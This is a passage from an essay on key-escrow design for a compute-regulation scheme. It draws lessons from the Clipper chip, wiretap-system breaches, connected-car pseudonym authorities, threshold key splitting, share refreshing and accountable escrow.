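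4. Police who intercepted the call used the family key to open the LEAF and read the serial number.
5. They sent the number to both agencies. The two shares together gave the unit key, which unlocked the temporary key and so the call.

The two agencies were NIST, which had also issued the standard, and a computing division of the Treasury. Both were part of the executive branch, as was the Justice Department, which sponsored the system. NIST described strict procedures for storing and releasing the shares, but a president who wanted to bypass them would have needed to overrule only people who worked for him.

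When the government asked for comments, seven federal organisations, 19 industry organisations and 213 individuals complained that it hadn't announced the details of the escrow system, according to NIST (1994). Related comments objected that it hadn't named the escrow agents and said that the system had to enforce the expiry of a wiretap order. The point about expiry is a good one, because the mathematics wouldn't have stopped police from using the unit key to decrypt a suspect's calls after the order ran out. Stable codes cause the same problem, since an official who has learned the name behind one can still identify that customer in later reports.

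Blaze found a different weakness. A Clipper chip would decrypt a call only after receiving a valid LEAF. It didn't have the other chip's unit key, so it could test the LEAF's checksum but not whether the LEAF contained the right temporary key. The checksum was 16 bits long, so about one random LEAF in $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ would pass. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system, had given Blaze a card with the same functions as the chip, and in 1994 he used it to show that a computer could try random LEAFs until the chip accepted one. The caller could then use the government's strong cipher to talk to any ordinary Clipper device, while the police got a random LEAF that didn't contain the temporary key. With a 64-bit checksum, the search would have taken over 500,000 years at a million tries a second.

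The government replied that its researchers had known about this weakness and accepted it. According to *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), users could defeat the access feature only by investing "substantial time and trouble". That would deter casual users, but police wanted the feature mainly for criminals, who have a reason to make the effort. A compute regulator should therefore require a proof or an audit of what each sealed name contains.

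Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a better checksum. The government would have had to protect a growing database of keys that spies would want. People could increasingly encrypt calls with free software, while Clipper required a special chip that, according to Crypto Museum, cost \$26 programmed. Criminals had no reason to buy a device that the police had announced they could tap. The NSA had also kept the cipher secret, so nobody outside could check it. AT&T's device was the only product to use the chip, and the programme was over by 1996. The government tried similar schemes, called "key recovery", and gave up around 2000.

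Blaze adds that police turned out not to need it. They encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 American wiretaps in 2010, and it did not prevent them from obtaining evidence in any of the six. The figure may understate the problem, since police may not seek a wiretap on a line they expect to be encrypted.

The commercial reasons for Clipper's failure don't apply to compute. Encrypting a name costs nothing, and a customer can't escape a compulsory report by downloading free software. The problem of storing valuable keys still applies fully, and it may even be worse, because Clipper had a separate key for each chip, while a single escrow key would decrypt every customer's name.

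### Break-ins at wiretapping systems

In 2015 British and American leaders again asked for access to encrypted messages. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had studied key escrow in 1997, argued against such access on three grounds in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

Their first objection is that escrow undoes forward secrecy, the practice of deleting each temporary key after use so that a thief who breaks in today can't read last year's messages. Anyone who steals an escrow key can read everything ever encrypted to it. Their second objection is that access for police makes software more complex, and complex software has more flaws. Their third is that the escrow keys become a concentrated target. Security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but neither method would give police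 access as quickly as they wanted.

Abelson and colleagues back this up with cases:

- In 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the wiretapping features of a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months. Vodafone hadn't bought those features. They came with an upgrade, without the auditing tools that might have exposed the intruders.
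- Insiders at Telecom Italia appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, politicians and journalists, apparently for money.
- Chinese hackers got into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out which of their own agents the Americans were watching.
- NSA tested telephone switches built to meet the government's wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one.

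A larger case followed in November 2024, when the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecom companies and stolen call records. The hackers had also copied some information that American police had requested under court orders. Press reports a month earlier had said that the hackers may have reached the systems the companies use to carry out wiretaps. Public accounts don't describe those systems as the weakness that let the hackers in, so the case is better evidence of what spies look for than of how they get it.

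### Why a name is easier to guard than a message

All these systems gave access to what people said or whom they called. A key that reveals only a company's name can do less damage, which answers part of the argument in *Keys Under Doormats*. Someone who steals it can't use it to read the customer's code or copy its model. The customer and the provider can still encrypt everything else with the strongest methods they know, including forward secrecy.

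Speed also matters less, because a training run lasts for weeks and a regulator might open a few names a year. The key can therefore be split into pieces and kept offline in several buildings. This removes the main reason Abelson and colleagues gave for expecting police to reject a split key. They were also writing about millions of apps and thousands of police forces. They accept that companies already escrow the keys to their own laptops, and that escrow works tolerably well inside a company or in a well-regulated industry within one country. Thirty compute customers under one regulator are closer to those cases than to the whole internet.

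The argument is weaker for a theft of the whole key. A thief who had the key and the regulator's files could read the history of every large developer, and a company can't change its name the way it can change a stolen password. The sealed field would be worth far more to a thief if it also contained card numbers and logs of internet addresses, as the 2024 Commerce form might suggest. A safer design would seal only the identity that the registrar has certified and leave the rest in the provider's files.

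The record of which customer identities have been released from escrow also needs protection. As with Google's database, a foreign intelligence service might care more about which companies the US government has begun to investigate than about who trains large models.

### Dividing the power to identify a car

Connected-car systems divide up the power to identify someone further than Clipper did. The cars broadcast their position and speed up to ten times a second so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. Each car signs its messages to keep strangers from faking them. But if a car always signed with the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could track its driver.

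Brecht, Therriault and colleagues (2018), in *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications*, describe the American answer, which carmakers designed with support from the US Department of Transportation. Each car gets at least 20 certificates a week, each under a different pseudonym, and changes certificates frequently, for example every five minutes. Several authorities produce them together:

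- A registration authority knows which car is asking for certificates, but it can't read the ones it passes on, because they are encrypted for the car.
- A pseudonym authority makes the certificates without knowing who gets them. The registration authority shuffles requests from many cars first. In the trial version it waited for 10,000 requests or a day's worth, whichever came first.
- Two linkage authorities each supply half of a number that goes into every certificate.
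- A misbehaviour authority collects reports of false messages and decides which to investigate.

Suppose the first linkage authority supplies 1011 for a certificate and the second supplies 0110. The pseudonym authority writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, then puts the result, 1101, in the certificate. Neither linkage authority can recognise 1101 by itself, because without the other's digits any result is possible.

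| Purpose | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|
| Find out whether two certificates belong to the same car | Misbehaviour authority, pseudonym authority, one linkage authority |
| Refuse the car new certificates | Misbehaviour authority, pseudonym authority, registration authority |
| Let other cars recognise and ignore its certificates | All five |

For the first purpose, the linkage authority can answer yes or no. For the second, the registration authority blocks the car without telling the misbehaviour authority which car it is. The system can thus stop an offender without naming anyone. A compute registrar could do the same by refusing to renew a credential.

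Linking also works only forwards. Each linkage authority starts with a secret number, called a seed, and hashes it every week to get the next week's seed. If both authorities publish a car's seeds for this week, anyone can calculate the numbers in its later certificates, but nobody can reverse the hash to find its earlier journeys. A judge could use the same method to let a compute regulator follow a suspect from the date of an order, but it would not help the regulator find out who ran an earlier suspicious job.

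Brecht and colleagues specify that no single organisation may run both the registration and pseudonym authorities, both linkage authorities, or the pseudonym authority and either linkage authority. They also strongly recommend that the pseudonym and linkage authorities require a signed authorisation for each request, limit how many requests they answer, and keep regularly audited logs.

European designs divide the work similarly. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) describes a system in which one authority enrols vehicles and another issues their pseudonyms. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) lists a further body, the Resolution Authority, which finds the vehicle behind a pseudonym.

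A compute scheme could copy the separation and the logs. Shuffling would do little to hide a report that is one of only three that week. The American designers also aimed only to stop any single authority from tracking a car, so two dishonest authorities may be able to do it together. Separating the organisations on paper doesn't show that they would refuse an improper request from their government. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes the system as now the main security mechanism for such messages in North America, but notes that a car with valid certificates can still broadcast a false position. Likewise, a provider with valid keys can sign a false FLOP total, however carefully the government divides the escrow.

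### Three holders out of five

The simplest way to involve several bodies in opening a name is to split the escrow key, so that a set number of them can use it together. Suppose there are five holders and any three are enough. A thief then has to compromise three. If each has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, and these risks are independent, the chance that exactly three are is

$$10 \times 0.05^3 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.113\%.$$

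The 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders from five. Adding the small chances that four or all five are compromised brings the total to about 0.12%.

Now suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when a valid request arrives, because of a power failure, a strike or a lost password. An opening fails if three or more are missing, and the same calculation gives about 0.9%. Other splits compare as follows:

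| Arrangement | Chance a thief gets the key in a year | Chance a valid request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 10% |
| Both of two, as with Clipper | 0.25% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.003% | 8% |

The 5% and 10% are assumptions, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Clipper's arrangement required both agencies' shares, which protected well against theft but meant that accidentally losing either share would have made the other useless.

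A failed request usually does less harm than a stolen key, because the regulator can try again but nobody can take back the key. That favours a high threshold for opening names. But if the threshold were four of five, permanently losing any two holders would make every name unrecoverable. A threshold of three of five survives the loss of any two holders and stops any two from opening a name by themselves. Brecht and colleagues use the same numbers for the "electors" who can replace the master certificate in the vehicle system. They want $2n + 1$ electors so that the system can tolerate the loss of $n$.

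All of this assumes that the holders are independent, which they are not if one government appoints all five. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the government orders its appointees to open whatever it likes and they obey, and that their other risks fall enough to keep each holder's total risk at 5%. The chance that somebody misuses the key rises from 0.12% to just over 2%, about seventeen times as high. An inspector who looked at each holder separately would see no difference. Five holders that bought the same security product would have a similar problem, because one flaw could expose all five shares.

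It would be better to choose holders that answer to different people. Two might be government bodies, such as a court and the legislature's audit office, and the others a university, a civil-liberties organisation and a foreign regulator. Splitting the key within one country protects customers from officials acting outside the law, but not from the country's legislature, which can order all the domestic holders to cooperate.

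Holders in several countries would help with that. Abelson and colleagues asked whether any single escrow agent could satisfy both the American and the Chinese governments, and whether one government's consent would be enough for an opening or both would have to agree. With a split key, the designers can choose whose consent is needed. Suppose the United States and the European Union had two shares each, Japan had one, and opening a name took three shares. Any two of the three could then open a name together, but none could do it alone. If the Americans left and took their shares, all three remaining holders would have to be available for every opening. If each had a 10% chance of being unavailable, 27% of requests would fail at the first attempt.

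A government might still object if the other two named one of its companies. The scheme could give it a veto by encrypting each name a second time under a key held by a court in the customer's home country, but that country could then shield its own developers.

The key that generates the codes needs the same split, since it too can unmask customers.

### Replacing keys and shares

If the shares never change, a thief can collect the three they need over several years. A holder with a 5% annual risk of being compromised has about a 40% chance of being compromised at least once in ten years, and the chance that a thief would collect three shares in that time is about 32%. If the holders replaced their shares every year, the ten-year risk would be about 1.2%.

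They can do this without changing the key. In the earlier toy example, the key was 6 and the shares were points on the line $6 + 4x$, modulo 11, so the three holders had 10, 3 and 7. To refresh them, the holders add a random line that is zero at $x = 0$, say $3x$. The new shares are 2, 9 and 5, which lie on $6 + 7x$. The key is still 6. But a thief who combines holder 1's old share with holder 3's new one gets

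$$7 \times 10 + 5 \times 5 = 95 \equiv 7 \pmod{11},$$

which is the wrong key. The holders also have to destroy their old shares, and an auditor can't easily prove that nobody kept a copy.

Replacing the key itself limits what a thief can read. With a new key each year, someone who steals the 2028 key can open only the names sealed in 2028. The holders can also destroy each key once nobody has a lawful use for it. But this achieves little unless customers' codes change too, because a name from 2028 would otherwise identify the same customer's reports for 2027.

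### Making improper openings visible

Customers can't tell whether the holders of a split key are misusing it. In *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, Kohlweiss and Miers (2015) assume that governments will eventually extract any central key, by hacking or coercion, even from an honest holder. They propose requiring the escrow authority to show afterwards whose messages it could have opened. This method, which they call accountable tracing, wouldn't stop abuse, but they expect the certainty of detection to deter mass surveillance.

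In a simplified version using the toy arithmetic modulo 23, the authority's public key is the pair (2, 18), and the authority knows the matching private key, 6. There is also a dummy public key, (2, 6), whose private key nobody knows.

1. When a customer renews its credential, the authority decides whether to make it traceable. If so, it takes its own pair, and if not, the dummy. It raises both numbers to a random power, say 3. Its own pair becomes (8, 13) and the dummy becomes (8, 9).
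2. The customer seals its name with whichever pair it receives. With realistically large numbers, it can't tell which kind it has.
3. The authority can open the name only if it sent a version of its own key.
4. At the end of the year, the authority must reveal the 3. The customer raises the dummy pair to that power and sees whether the result is the pair it received. The authority can't lie, because no power turns (2, 6) into (8, 13).

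This fits well with credentials that a registrar renews every week. In the basic version, however, the authority has to choose whom to trace before the reports arrive, and a compute regulator usually becomes suspicious afterwards. Kohlweiss and Miers address this in an extended version, where the customer seals its names with its own key. At each renewal, the customer sends the private half of that key to the authority, encrypted with the pair it has just received. If that pair is traceable, the authority can then read the customer's old reports as well.

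This approach assumes a suspect will renew, which is reasonable for a telephone contract, but a developer that finished one large job and never rented chips again would stay anonymous. The authority could also make all thirty customers traceable and admit it a year later. The customers would at least find out, if the law forced the authority to publish its random numbers.

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, aim to prevent abuse before it happens. Kaptchuk's *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors* explains that the master key shouldn't work at all unless a warrant meets the published policy and the request has left an audit trail. An official who stole the key or tried to skip these steps couldn't use it. Green and colleagues offer one construction for communications sent after a warrant and a more powerful one that also covers earlier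 communications, which they single out as the harder technical challenge. A compute regulator would mostly need the second, because companies would file reports before any suspicion arose.

Ordinary tools could give a compute scheme some assurance that the key is used only for court orders recorded in a public log. Each holder's device could be set to use its share of the key only after checking a judge's signature on the report number and finding a matching log entry. The entry could be a hash of the order, salted with a random number, so that outsiders could count the orders without reading them. When the secrecy ended, the court would publish the order and the random number, and anyone could check that they matched the hash. This protection depends on the devices rather than the mathematics of the key, so three holders could bypass it by replacing their devices.

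Public counts would expose less determined cheating. If each holder publishes how often it has used its share, and every opening takes exactly three shares, twelve authorised openings should produce 36 uses. A total of 39 would mean that somebody had opened an extra name. The holders should also publish how many customers and reports the openings covered. The totals would still match if three holders agreed to leave the same opening out of their logs, which is another reason to choose holders who are unlikely to collude.
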